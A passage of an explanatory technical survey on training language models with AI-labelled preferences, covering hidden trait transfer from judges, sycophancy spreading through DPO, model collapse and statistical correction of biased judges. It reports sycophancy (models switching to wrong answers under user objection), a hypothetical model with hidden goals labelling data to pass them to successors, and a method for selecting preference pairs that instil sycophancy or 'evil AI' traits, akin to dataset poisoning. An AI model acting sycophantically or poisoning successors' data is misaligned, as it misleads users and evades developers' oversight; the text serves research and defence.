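Here d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for an attempt c, and k(c) measures how much more likely that attempt becomes as the student's preference shifts towards the first animal. The judges' scores must differ in favour of attempts that are connected, inside the student, with the animal.

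The connections between the animal and the judge's preferences are accidental. Judges tended to favour invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Telling the judge to hate the animal left most of the number preferences unchanged. The researchers reran six designs with different wordings of the instruction. Transfer occurred in five designs when the judge was told to love the animal, in three when it was told to hate the animal, and in two when the instruction only mentioned the animal. So some of what passed to the student came from the animal's name being in the prompt.

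With a judge from the other model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 designs. They also found none in 16 tests with judges of 8 billion parameters, even when the judge came from the student's own family. These judges' scores still varied with the animal, but the judges favoured different texts from the student's usual judge. The differences in their scores had a correlation of at most 0.12 with the usual judge's. There could still be an effect too small for these tests to detect.

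Changes in the probability of an animal's name seldom changed the trained model's answers. In two of the twelve designs where the researchers sampled answers, the model chose the judge's animal more often, but by less than one percentage point. Neither increase was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

They repeated the procedure with judges instructed to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. The student's preference had reliably changed by the end of training in six of the twelve designs, but in two of those six it moved away from the judge's trait. Students also became more likely to describe their own manner as rude or harsh, but the choices implied by these probabilities moved towards the judge's trait only in Qwen students, and by at most one percentage point. These slight changes in how the students describe themselves do not necessarily mean that they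 treat users more harshly.

### Whether a judge's misalignment could grow

These experiments bear on a broader argument against feedback from models. If a labelling model passes on a flaw that its developers have not noticed, and the trained model later labels data for its successor, the flaw can survive for many generations without any person having approved it. Each round of optimisation may also strengthen it. A model with hidden goals could even choose labels that give its successor the same goals. Human labellers would interrupt the chain, since they have no reason to share the model's flaw.

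If each generation of models acquires g times as much of a trait as the one before, n generations multiply the trait by gⁿ, so it grows only if g is above 1. After three generations, an eighth of the trait remains if g is 0.5, and the trait has grown by 73 percent if g is 1.2. The experiments with animals did not measure g over such a chain, because the student never became the judge. Optimisation can push g above 1. In the earlier calculation, it turned a slight imbalance in favour of jargon into a strong habit, but that trait was visible in the answers.

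Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a large hidden effect in a real training pipeline, which they describe in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Their result weakens the objection that hidden effects are small and come from artificial settings. That objection fits the experiments above, where the preferences were for animals, the judges had been told to think about them constantly, and the students' sampled answers barely changed. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released its training data. Their test asks a factual question that the model answers correctly, then has the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer in 12 percent of cases before DPO and 32 percent after it.

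About half of the preference pairs were labelled without a judge, by preferring a response from Qwen3-32B to one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent when the labels were reversed. Yet the dataset contained no clear example of a model giving in. Only 4 percent of it was multi-turn conversation, and the preferred responses agreed with the user about as often as the rejected ones.

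If one model C writes every chosen response and another model R writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]

The student therefore learns to be more like C and less like R, including in ways the training examples do not show. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students using different pairs of models as C and R. The log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates. Six other preference-training methods had an effect at least as large as DPO's. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone had less than half the effect, so the comparison with the rejected responses matters.

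This sizeable change in behaviour shows that hidden transfer is not limited to toy settings. It is not evidence that a judge passes on its own misalignment, because the trait came from the models that wrote the responses. In the other main part of the OLMo data, GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing responses from the output of 23 models, and training on that part alone raised sycophancy less than half as much. The team studied only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used a single test of sycophancy.

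### Whether unrelated models are a safeguard

A developer might avoid transfer by choosing a judge from another model family, since Kim and Choi found no transfer from judges built on other models. This would rule out some common arrangements, such as the version of direct-RLAIF in which Lee and colleagues used the starting policy as its own judge. It might also fail with ordinary text, because OLMo became more sycophantic by learning from a pair of Qwen models, which belong to a different family.

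Hu and colleagues give another example, based on an existing method called logit-linear selection. They gave OLMo 2 1B an instruction to be extremely sycophantic, or to be an evil AI, and scored each pair in a large preference dataset by

[log p(chosen | s) − log p(rejected | s)] − [log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)]

where s is the instruction. A high score means that the instruction increased the model's preference for the chosen response. The team kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 740,000. DPO on these pairs increased the trait in OLMo 2 1B and in four unrelated models. Such pairs can appear to have nothing to do with the instruction. The dataset covers many subjects, so it may contain features that different models connect with sycophancy in the same way, whereas a list of numbers offers mainly the quirks of one model. Here too, the model selected pairs from a large stock and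 did not label every pair it received, so the experiment is closer to deliberate poisoning of a dataset than to ordinary AI feedback.

### Finding a hidden trait

If an instruction shaped a dataset, searching for the instruction that best explains the data may recover it. Hu and colleagues built a method called SALVE on this idea. It replaces the model's system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, with a block of numbers, and adjusts those numbers until the model predicts the data well. It then prompts the model to describe the block in words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. On lists of numbers generated by teacher models with a preference for a particular animal, 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the correct animal.

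The method also worked on the preference data selected for sycophancy or misalignment. For almost every student model, at least one of three searches produced a text that usually let another language model guess the trait. Searches on randomly chosen pairs almost never produced such a text. But a recovered text can include invented details, and a single instruction may capture only the strongest effect in a dataset. The team tested the method only on data in which they had planted a trait.

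SALVE sometimes found a trait that the student had not learned. Llama 3 students trained on the number lists showed little change, although the lists contained enough information to identify the animal. The preference for the animal appeared when the team added 16 arbitrary tokens to the students' system prompt during both training and testing. A trait's failure to transfer under one training setup is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

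Removing the examples that cause a trait can be harder than detecting the trait. Blank and colleagues compared the internal changes that DPO had caused in OLMo with the difference between the two responses in each pair, and removed up to 60,000 of the best-matching pairs, but sycophancy did not fall. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the part of the data written by the two Qwen models were enough to reproduce the full effect, so the signal was spread too widely for this filtering to work. Blank and colleagues instead recommend using models with similar levels of sycophancy to write the chosen and rejected responses.

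A developer can also test a judge before training. Kim and Choi measured whether a trait changed the judge's scores on the student's own text, and whether that change would push the student towards the trait. The measurements identified the three designs with rude, harsh or persuasive judges in which no transfer appeared, and predicted the direction in which the others first moved. But the developer has to name each trait in advance, so the test would miss a flaw nobody had thought of. SALVE doesn't require such a list, but it can only be used after the judge has produced the labels.

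## Repeated rounds of training on model-made data

Developers usually run more than one round of preference training. In each round, the current policy generates responses, a labelling model chooses among them, and the next policy is trained on those choices. Over many rounds, small errors can build up or fade, depending on what information enters the loop from outside.

### Collapse without selection

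The simplest loop has no labelling model. Suppose a developer fits a normal distribution to n data points by maximum likelihood, draws n new points from it, throws the old points away and fits again. The estimated variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. Any sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too low on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds, the expected variance is

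original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, an average of about 37 percent of the variance is left after 100 rounds. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13 percent. The mean also drifts, with a root-mean-square error of 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would correct the average variance, but a typical run would still lose almost two thirds of its variance because chance errors multiply from round to round.

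Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this problem, called model collapse, widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. According to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), the *Nature* paper showed that indiscriminate training on model output can cause irreversible defects and that the tails of the distribution disappear. In a language model, the tails include rare facts and unusual styles.

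The result changes if the developer keeps the old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that real and model-made data normally accumulate. Suppose the developer keeps the 100 real points and adds 100 model-made ones each round. The new points make up half of the data at first, then a third, then a quarter, so each round's sampling error has less effect than the last. Even as the real points become a tiny share of the total, the expected variance never falls below 98 percent of the original, and the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first fit.

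*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that accumulating more unfiltered model output can keep the error bounded but doesn't move the model closer to the truth. Improvement requires some way to select the better outputs.

### What selection adds

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed repeated training on selected model outputs in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They were motivated by image generators such as Midjourney, which shows users four pictures and lets them enlarge a favourite. The enlarged pictures went into a public dataset that later models can train on. In alignment, a labelling model can do the selecting instead of users.

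In each round, the current model produces K candidates, and the curator picks candidate i with probability

e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_K))

where r is the reward. For two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next model trains only on the picks. When K is large, the denominator is close to K times the average of e^r, so each round gives

new probability = old probability × e^r / (average of e^r)

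Over t rounds, selection multiplies probabilities by e^(tr). A single round of KL-penalised training multiplies them by e^(r/λ), so t rounds of selection have the same effect as one KL-penalised round with λ = 1/t. Ten rounds that each look cautious therefore have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty.

In this example, the gardeners prefer the short answer, A, to the magnesium answer, B, by 60 to 40, and the model starts out giving each answer half the time. The table shows how often the model gives A after repeated selection. In the last column, a labelling model makes the choices and prefers B by 52 to 48.

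| Rounds | Gardeners choose from many candidates | Gardeners choose from pairs | Labelling model chooses from many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 48% |
| 5 | 88% | 74% | 40% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% | 31% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% | 17% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2% |

Over repeated rounds of training, the option that the labelling model prefers determines the final result, and the strength of that preference affects only how quickly training gets there. If people prefer option A to option B 60 percent of the time, a labelling model that estimates 51 percent still leads to A. One that estimates 48 percent leads to B, although its estimate is only slightly worse.

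Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward. Improvement thus depends on variety. As the responses become more alike, the variance shrinks and progress stops. In the limit, only responses with exactly the highest reward survive, in the same proportions relative to each other as at the start. The loop can only reweight what the original model already produced, so it cannot discover a better response than the best of those.

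The team also ran the loop on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures and the team kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the generator was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in its chosen class, no class was explicitly favoured, but the proportions still grew more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A labelling model that is more confident when judging one kind of answer could have the same effect.

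### What reference data protects against

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, proved that the loop can be sensitive to small reward errors when it trains only on selected output. If some responses score just below the best one, an error barely larger than that difference can make the loop end at a set of responses that shares none with the set it would otherwise have reached.

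Developers can limit this by mixing reference data into every round. Let m be the share of reference data, which might be real data or samples from the original model. The update becomes

new model = m × reference + (1 − m) × selected responses

The next table shows where the loop with many candidates settles if the reference data contain A and B equally often.

| Share of reference data | Final share of A, gardeners choose | Final share of A, labelling model prefers B by 52 to 48 |
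|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 93% | 23% |
| 20% | 76% | 42% |
| 50% | 59% | 48% |

Reference data keep the new model close to the old one, so they limit useful changes as well as harmful ones. At a share of 50 percent, the faulty labelling model does little damage, but correct choices also achieve little. The reference data cannot correct the labelling model because they contain no information about which answer gardeners prefer.

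Ferbach and colleagues proved that the expected reward (measured as e^r) stays above its level in the reference data. They also proved a limit on how far the model can move. If m is greater than (K − 1)/K, the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds

−log(1 − (K − 1)(1 − m)/m)

With pairs and 80 percent reference data, the limit is 0.29. In that case, the bound from Zhao and colleagues implies that reward errors of up to 0.5 can change the probability of any set of responses by at most 8 percentage points, however many rounds follow. The condition requires more than half reference data for pairs and more than three quarters for sets of four. Below these thresholds, nobody has proved whether a loop with a finite number of candidates always settles. The condition may be stricter than necessary, since the loop in the table settles with only 5 percent reference data.

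On CIFAR-10, Ferbach and colleagues trained on a mix of two thirds real pictures and one third selected model-made ones. The ten classes stayed roughly equal in size, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

### Verifiers that are partly wrong

Not every loop tries to maximise a score. A developer can also use a verifier, which accepts or rejects each output according to whether it looks right. Yi and colleagues analysed this kind of loop for linear regression, where a model estimates the unknown θ in y = xθ + noise. The verifier believes that the answer lies within a distance r of some centre c, and accepts a generated data point if

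|y − xc| ≤ r|x| + an allowance for noise

The accepted points give a new estimate of θ, and the process repeats. Filtering removes some of the random error left by a small real dataset, but it also pulls the estimate towards c. A round therefore helps when the reduction in random error outweighs the verifier's bias. Over many rounds, the verifier's influence accumulates and that of the original data fades. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the estimate converges to c however strict the verifier is, though a stricter one makes it converge faster.

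Suppose the truth is 0, the verifier's centre is 0.3 and the first estimate is −0.5. If each round halves the distance to the centre, the next estimates are −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25, and they approach 0.3. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the first round, is still 0.1 after the second, and then rises towards 0.3. A developer who tested only the first two rounds would see a large improvement that seemed to last. If the first estimate were 1 instead, the error would fall every round and level off at 0.3. A developer therefore cannot tell from early gains whether the final model will be better or worse than the current one.

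Experiments with neural networks showed the predicted early gains. Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10 percent of its output that a verifier scored as most realistic. The verifier was trained on 60,000 real digits. The generator's best result was 21.2 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. This was close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 digits. With weaker verifiers, image quality stopped improving early or declined, and retraining without a verifier severely damaged the images.

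They also trained a language model with 135 million parameters to summarise news. When they retrained it each round on the best eighth of its own summaries, it improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Retraining on unfiltered summaries brought no clear change. But the filter scored each summary by its overlap with a reference summary from the dataset, so every round added outside information about the correct result. A labelling model that judges summaries without a reference would not supply that information.

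The amount of data per round also matters. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Spend Wisely* that if a developer selects the same number of examples, n, in every round, there is at least a one in four chance that the final reward falls short of the best possible by at least a constant divided by √n. Selecting more examples each round can close this gap. In their simplest case, the generator produces normally distributed numbers and the filter favours those near a target. If the generator and the filter have equal spread, each round halves the distance to the target. It also halves any error left over from earlier rounds, so precision matters most at the end, and the best plan is to double the data each round. Over five rounds, the last round gets 52 percent of the data. In experiments on image denoising and mathematics, increasing the amount of data each round also worked better than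 keeping it constant.

The target in that theorem is the highest reward as measured by the filter, so a developer who follows the plan with a biased labelling model will get closer to the responses that model scores highest.

### Curators who disagree

The calculation for the gardeners assumed that they were all undecided and that each chose A 60 percent of the time. The same figure could come from two groups, 60 percent who always want A and 40 percent who always want B. If each person picks from many candidates, both answers are almost always available, so 60 percent of the picks are A in every round and the loop settles at 60 to 40 instead of eliminating B. With four candidates, as in Midjourney, it settles at about 68 to 32, because some sets contain only one of the answers. With two candidates, A takes over at the same speed as in the earlier table, because A wins 60 percent of the pairs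 that contain both answers whether people are undecided or split into two groups.

A labelling model with a single reward cannot preserve this division. If it has learned from the pooled choices, it gives A a lead of 0.41, and B disappears however many candidates it sees. Replacing a divided group of people with an accurate model of their average choices can therefore change the outcome from lasting variety to near uniformity. (A KL penalty can push out a minority's answer within a single round, but here the elimination happens through repetition.)

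Zhao and colleagues model disagreement differently. Each candidate gets its own random draw of taste, as if a different person had scored it. With many candidates, the loop converges on the responses with the highest average of e^u, where u is a person's score. This average gives great weight to high scores. If half of people score a response at 2 and the other half at −1, its average of e^u is 3.9. A response that everyone scores at 1 has an average of 2.7 and loses, even though its mean score is twice as high. The model has no lasting groups whose members choose for themselves, so it cannot produce the stable division in the example.

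Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, consider two curators with different roles. The Owner, who stands for the developer, selects the outputs on which the next model trains. The Public then selects which of that model's outputs people share and keep, and those go into the dataset for later rounds. The paper describes three outcomes:

| Relation between the curators' favourite outputs | What survives |
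|---|---|
| The same favourites | Those favourites |
| Some favourites in common | Only the shared ones |
| No favourites in common | Among the Owner's favourites, the ones the Public likes most |

Variety therefore falls when preferences agree, and the Owner has the decisive say when they conflict. If a labelling model selects for the Owner, users giving feedback after release could only choose among the answers that model already ranks highest.

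Falahati and colleagues also state an impossibility theorem. When the curators' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can do all three of the following: keep the outputs that only one curator favours, give both curators equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting model.

The Owner's advantage depends heavily on how the paper sets up the loop. The paper assumes, for simplicity, that the next model's output is identical to the Owner's selection, so the Public's choices do not directly change the model. If the model instead trained on outputs that had passed both selections, then with many candidates each round would multiply an output's probability by e^(r_O) · e^(r_P), where r_O and r_P are the two curators' rewards. The loop would converge on the output with the highest total reward, whoever chose first. For example, if three outputs scored 1, 0.8 and 0 with the Owner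 and 0, 0.8 and 1 with the Public, the loop would converge on the second, with a total of 1.6, rather than on the Owner's favourite, as in the paper's theorem. Feedback from the public can therefore have real influence if it determines what the model trains on.

The paper tests its theory with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and curators who care only about the number of words in a response. When the Owner and the Public both wanted four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. When the Owner wanted shorter responses than the Public, the average first moved towards the Owner's range and then settled around four words. The paper gives the Owner's range in that test as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so it is unclear whether the final length satisfied the Owner.

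### When models train on each other's output

The outputs of different models also mix on the web and in shared datasets. Zhang and colleagues studied two models that each train on real data, their own output and the other model's output, some of it selected by people. A larger share of human-selected data improves alignment for an isolated model but can worsen it when there are two models.

For example, suppose that selecting a model's captions for human preference directly raises their appeal by 1 unit but removes 1 unit of detail. If each unit of detail adds 0.8 units of appeal, the captions are still more appealing by 0.2. An image model then trains on these captions and produces plainer images. Captions for those images lose another 0.5 units of detail, the next round removes 0.25, and so on, with the total loss approaching 2. The net change in appeal approaches 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so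 selection that at first improved the captions eventually makes them worse.

Zhang and colleagues give a similar mathematical example, in which a direct gain of 1 turns into a loss of 0.5. But the two models in it influence each other so strongly that, under the paper's own update rule, repeated training would move them away from the final state. Their experiment with image generators is better evidence. It simulated people's choices with a colour score, which favoured warm colours for one generator and cool colours for the other. The team added 2,000 selected pictures to the 8,000 training examples that the warm generator received in each round. This raised its score when at most 30 percent of its generated data came from the cool generator. With a larger share, the same addition lowered its score, because more of the selected data reflected the preference for cool colours.

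In a second experiment, one small language model summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, but each improved on the kind of text that the other handled. A developer who checked only the original tasks would have missed these improvements.

Real data limits these effects. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the share of real data is high enough for the two models to settle, the change in alignment compared with training on real data alone is at most proportional to the share of generated data. This limit applies to improvements as well as harm.

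### Models that reward themselves

In self-rewarding training, the policy is its own labelling model, so no outside judgment enters. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that repeated rounds can overcome a poor start. Their result concerns a different reward from the one in the warnings above, so it does not contradict them.

Practical self-rewarding systems have a model evaluate the quality of its own responses. To make the mathematics manageable, Fu and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a response:

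r(x, y) = log π(y|x)

With this reward, the formula behind DPO gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/λ)

If λ = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which makes the model surer of whichever answer it already favoured. If a model gives the magnesium answer 55 percent of the time and the better answer 45 percent, the magnesium answer's share grows to 60, 69, 83 and then 96 percent over four rounds.

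The theorem limits how often the model remains unsure. After T rounds with n examples each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its top answer, so it is large when that probability is low. The constant c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its top answer in any round, and γ is the smallest gap, in log probability, between that answer and the runner-up. The part with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as the rounds continue, so the method overcomes a poor start, where "poor" means that the model gives its top answer a low probability, not that it has the wrong preferences. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true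 preference".

The guarantee therefore applies to the model's reward, not people's. It is useful where a model's most likely answer is usually correct, as it may be in mathematics, and Fu and colleagues cite research in which this kind of reward did better than trained reward models on reasoning tasks. On questions of preference, the same process can make a model permanently favour the wrong answer. Near-certainty about one answer also counts as success under the theorem, but on a prompt with several good answers it would count as collapse in a test of variety.

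### Whether collapse is an outdated worry

In the lecture on synthetic data, Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry". On this view, it happens mainly when a single model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output. Developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several different models as teachers, removing duplicates and filtering strictly for quality. Lambert concludes that developers can and should use synthetic data on a large scale.

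The theory supports this for the original form of collapse, in which repeated sampling loses variance and rare cases. Keeping the real data is enough to stop it in the example with the normal distribution, and a good verifier can turn decline into improvement. The simplest version of the problem also requires developers to throw away all their real data after every round, which few would do.

But a quality filter is itself a kind of labelling model, and a strict one makes the policy converge faster on the kind of answer it scores highly. Removing duplicates does not help when differently worded answers share the same bias. Using several teachers helps only with errors they do not share, and judges from different model families have many errors in common. Concern about repeated training is therefore justified when one labelling model, or several with the same bias, selects the data in every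 round and little outside information enters. Lambert also warns that synthetic preference data can carry "tricky second-order effects", so the two positions are closer than the lecture's heading suggests.

How much of this a developer will see depends on the number of rounds. With many candidates, a reward difference of d changes the odds between two answers tenfold in 2.3/d rounds. The labelling model preferred the magnesium answer by 52 to 48, so a tenfold change would take 29 rounds, and a developer would see almost nothing after three or four. A bias that favours one kind of answer by 90 to 10 would produce the same change in about one round, and ordinary testing should catch it.

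The starting point of each round also matters. The calculations apply when every model continues from the last one. If a developer instead restarts from the original policy each time, with the same labelling model and the same penalty, the tenth round pushes the policy no harder than the first towards the outputs that model rates highest. Wolf and colleagues also found restarting safer in their experiment with fresh gold labels. Restarting loses this protection if the developer replaces the labelling model each round with one trained on the latest policy's output, because the labels can then carry the bias from round to round.

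## Correcting AI labels with a small set of human labels

A few human labels can bring in the outside information that a loop of model-made labels lacks, but simply adding them to the AI labels leaves most of the bias in place. Suppose 60 percent of gardeners prefer the short answer to questions like the tomato one, while the labelling model picks it only 40 percent of the time. With 1,000 human labels and 19,000 AI labels, the average label is

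0.05 · 0.60 + 0.95 · 0.40 = 0.41

A reward model trained on the mixture learns a score difference of −0.36 and still favours the magnesium answer. In this example, the human labels would have to outnumber the AI labels to change the result, and every extra AI label makes it worse. Lee and colleagues likewise combined human and AI labels and saw no improvement over human labels alone.

### Why a judge's choices do not reveal its bias

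A developer might hope to estimate the bias from the AI labels themselves and remove it without asking anyone. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show why this fails. They write the log odds that a judge prefers A to B as

(θ_A − θ_B) + t · (x_A − x_B) + κ

Here θ is the quality of a response, x records a feature such as added elaboration, t is the judge's taste for that feature, and κ is its preference for whichever response it sees first. Now add δ · x to the quality of every response and subtract δ from t. The two changes cancel, so the judge's choices are exactly as probable as before. If elaborate answers have a lead of 0.8, they may be better by 0.8, or the judge may simply like elaboration. No number of comparisons can separate the two explanations. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data contained no information about t, and collecting 26 times as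 many comparisons did not help. (Position bias is different, because a developer can show the same pair in both orders.)

Software will still return an estimate of t if the developer adds an assumption, usually that quality and elaboration are unrelated. If they are in fact related, the correction removes real differences in quality from the scores. In one set of news summaries that people had scored, longer summaries tended to be better. Correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52 to 43 percent.

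Xu and colleagues propose two solutions. One is to show the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, so that θ cancels and the choice reveals t. This works only if the elaboration adds nothing of value, and someone has to decide whether it does. The other is to collect some trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. In their tests with ten or more trusted labels, this rule never approved a harmful correction, but it approved useful corrections only 34 percent of the time with ten labels and 59 percent with forty.

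### Subtracting the judge's error

Trusted labels can do more than approve or reject a correction. If the judge also labels the pairs that people have labelled, the developer can measure its error on those pairs and subtract it everywhere:

corrected loss = AI-label loss on the large set − (AI-label loss on the small set − human-label loss on the small set)

Each term is an average over pairs, so if both sets are random samples from the same population, the two AI-label terms cancel in expectation. The expected value of what remains is the loss that human labels would have given on the large set, however inaccurate the AI judge is. Survey statisticians have long used this method, which machine learning researchers now call prediction-powered inference.

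The preference loss is linear in the label, so for one kind of pair the correction adjusts the average label. Suppose the judge picks the short answer in 40 percent of the large set. On 500 pairs with both kinds of label, the judge picks it 41 percent of the time and people pick it 59 percent. The corrected average is 0.40 − (0.41 − 0.59) = 0.58, and the reward model now learns a reward difference of 0.32 in favour of the short answer.

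Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, rewrite the correction as a new target for each pair. A pair without a human label keeps its AI label, a. A pair with a human label z gets the target

a + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) · (z − a)

If people label a quarter of the pairs, the factor is 4. Where the judge chose the wrong response, the target becomes 4 instead of 1, or −3 instead of 0. These larger corrections make up for similar mistakes in the pairs that people didn't label. But a target of 4 gives the loss −4 log σ(d) + 3 log σ(−d), which falls without bound as d grows. A flexible model could memorise such pairs and push the two responses' scores further apart without learning anything about similar pairs. The proofs for this method avoid the problem by assuming that score differences stay within fixed limits.

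The judge must also not have been trained on the human labels used for the correction. A judge that has memorised those labels will match them, so the measured error will be near zero even if the error on other pairs is large. This matters when the judge is a reward model fitted to the developer's own human data. Pham and colleagues saw a weaker benefit when the model being trained supplied its own labels.

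### Debiased DPO

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to direct preference optimization (DPO). The starting model writes two responses to each prompt, and the judge labels these pairs. The judge also labels a smaller set of pairs that already have human labels. For each pair in the smaller set, the method computes the DPO loss with the AI label and with the human label. It then subtracts the average difference (AI minus human) from the loss on the larger set. Ordinary DPO training minimises this corrected loss.

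The human-labelled pairs often come from an older dataset whose responses another model wrote, and the judge's error may differ between the two sets. Suppose half of the current model's responses contain lists, compared with a quarter of the older model's, and the judge makes mistakes only when exactly one response has a list. Such pairs make up 50 percent of the new data but 37.5 percent of the old, so the plain correction removes only three quarters of the bias. Debiased DPO therefore multiplies each human-labelled pair's contribution by a density ratio:

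w = [p_new(A)/p_old(A)] · [p_new(B)/p_old(B)]

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the current and older models would write the response. In the example, a response with a list has a ratio of 0.50/0.25 = 2, and one without has 0.50/0.75 = 2/3. A pair with one of each gets a weight of 4/3, which raises 37.5 percent to the required 50.

Real responses have no such simple probabilities, and the older model may be unavailable. Xia and colleagues train a classifier to tell old pairs from new ones and derive the weights from it. If the training data has equal numbers of each, a pair that the classifier gives an 80 percent probability of being new gets a weight of 0.80/0.20 = 4. Reweighting cannot help if the new model produces a kind of response that the old data does not contain.

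The main guarantee compares the trained policy with the one that DPO would reach from unlimited human labels. The difference in reward is at most of the order of

(1/(λε)) · [(v/N)^(1/4) + (vν/n)^(1/4) + √ν · error in the weights]

N is the number of AI labels, n is the number of human labels, v measures how flexible the policy is, ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. A more accurate judge reduces both the number of human labels needed and the effect of errors in the weights. Halving the middle term takes 16 times as many human labels, or four times as many under stricter conditions that turn the fourth roots into square roots.

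The guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so it handles disagreement between people the same way that model does. It also depends on ε, the lowest probability that the starting model gives to any response. A long response can have a probability far below one in a trillion, so the bound shows how the error shrinks but is no use for estimating its size. A companion method, DIPO, drops the Bradley–Terry model and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the starting model's. A version of DIPO provably extracts as much as possible from the human labels, but the proof covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy, not training.

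### What AI labels add to each human label

Removing bias does not remove chance error, because the correction rests on a small sample. The simplest case is estimating a policy's win rate when it is near 50 percent. Suppose AI labels are unlimited and the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. With n human labels alone, the variance of the estimate is 0.25/n. The plain correction averages the difference between the AI and human labels, which is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't. If they agree on a share q of pairs, its variance is

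(1 − q)/n

At 75 percent agreement, this equals 0.25/n, so the AI labels have gained nothing. Below 75 percent, they do harm. A better estimate gives the judge only partial weight:

human average + c · (AI average on the large set − AI average on the small set)

The best c equals the correlation between the two labels, which here is 2q − 1, and the variance becomes

0.25 · (1 − (2q − 1)²)/n

The table shows how many human labels would give the same precision as 1,000 human labels combined with unlimited AI labels.

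| Agreement between judge and people | Plain correction | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 625 | 1,042 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| 85% | 1,667 | 1,961 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 2,778 |
| 95% | 5,000 | 5,263 |

The higher rows are hard to reach because people disagree with each other. Two annotators agree on roughly 75 percent of summary pairs. At that rate, the earlier model of shared and personal taste implies that even a judge with perfect knowledge of the shared standard would match a single annotator only about 82 percent of the time. With unlimited labels from that judge, 1,000 human labels would be worth about 1,700.

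Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved a related limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024). If the LLM judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This limit does not apply to the 90 percent row, where the judge is right 90 percent of the time and the model succeeds only half the time. The theorem matters most when developers evaluate a new model that is better than any available judge. Preferences often have no correct answer, so the theorem's condition about accuracy does not carry over exactly to preference labels.

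These figures all concern one average. Correcting the labels used to train a policy is harder, because training depends on the judge's error for every kind of prompt and response. A thousand human labels may be enough to estimate the overall win rate precisely, but only a handful of them may be about, say, medical advice. Training also moves the policy towards responses on which nobody has measured the judge's error.

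Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept some bias in exchange for less chance error. Their method mixes three gradients (the directions in which training would move the model): one from the human labels, and one each from the AI labels on the small and large sets. Let a be the weight on the human labels. The bias that remains is 1 − a times the judge's bias, B, and with unlimited AI labels the best choice is

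a = B² / (B² + S/n)

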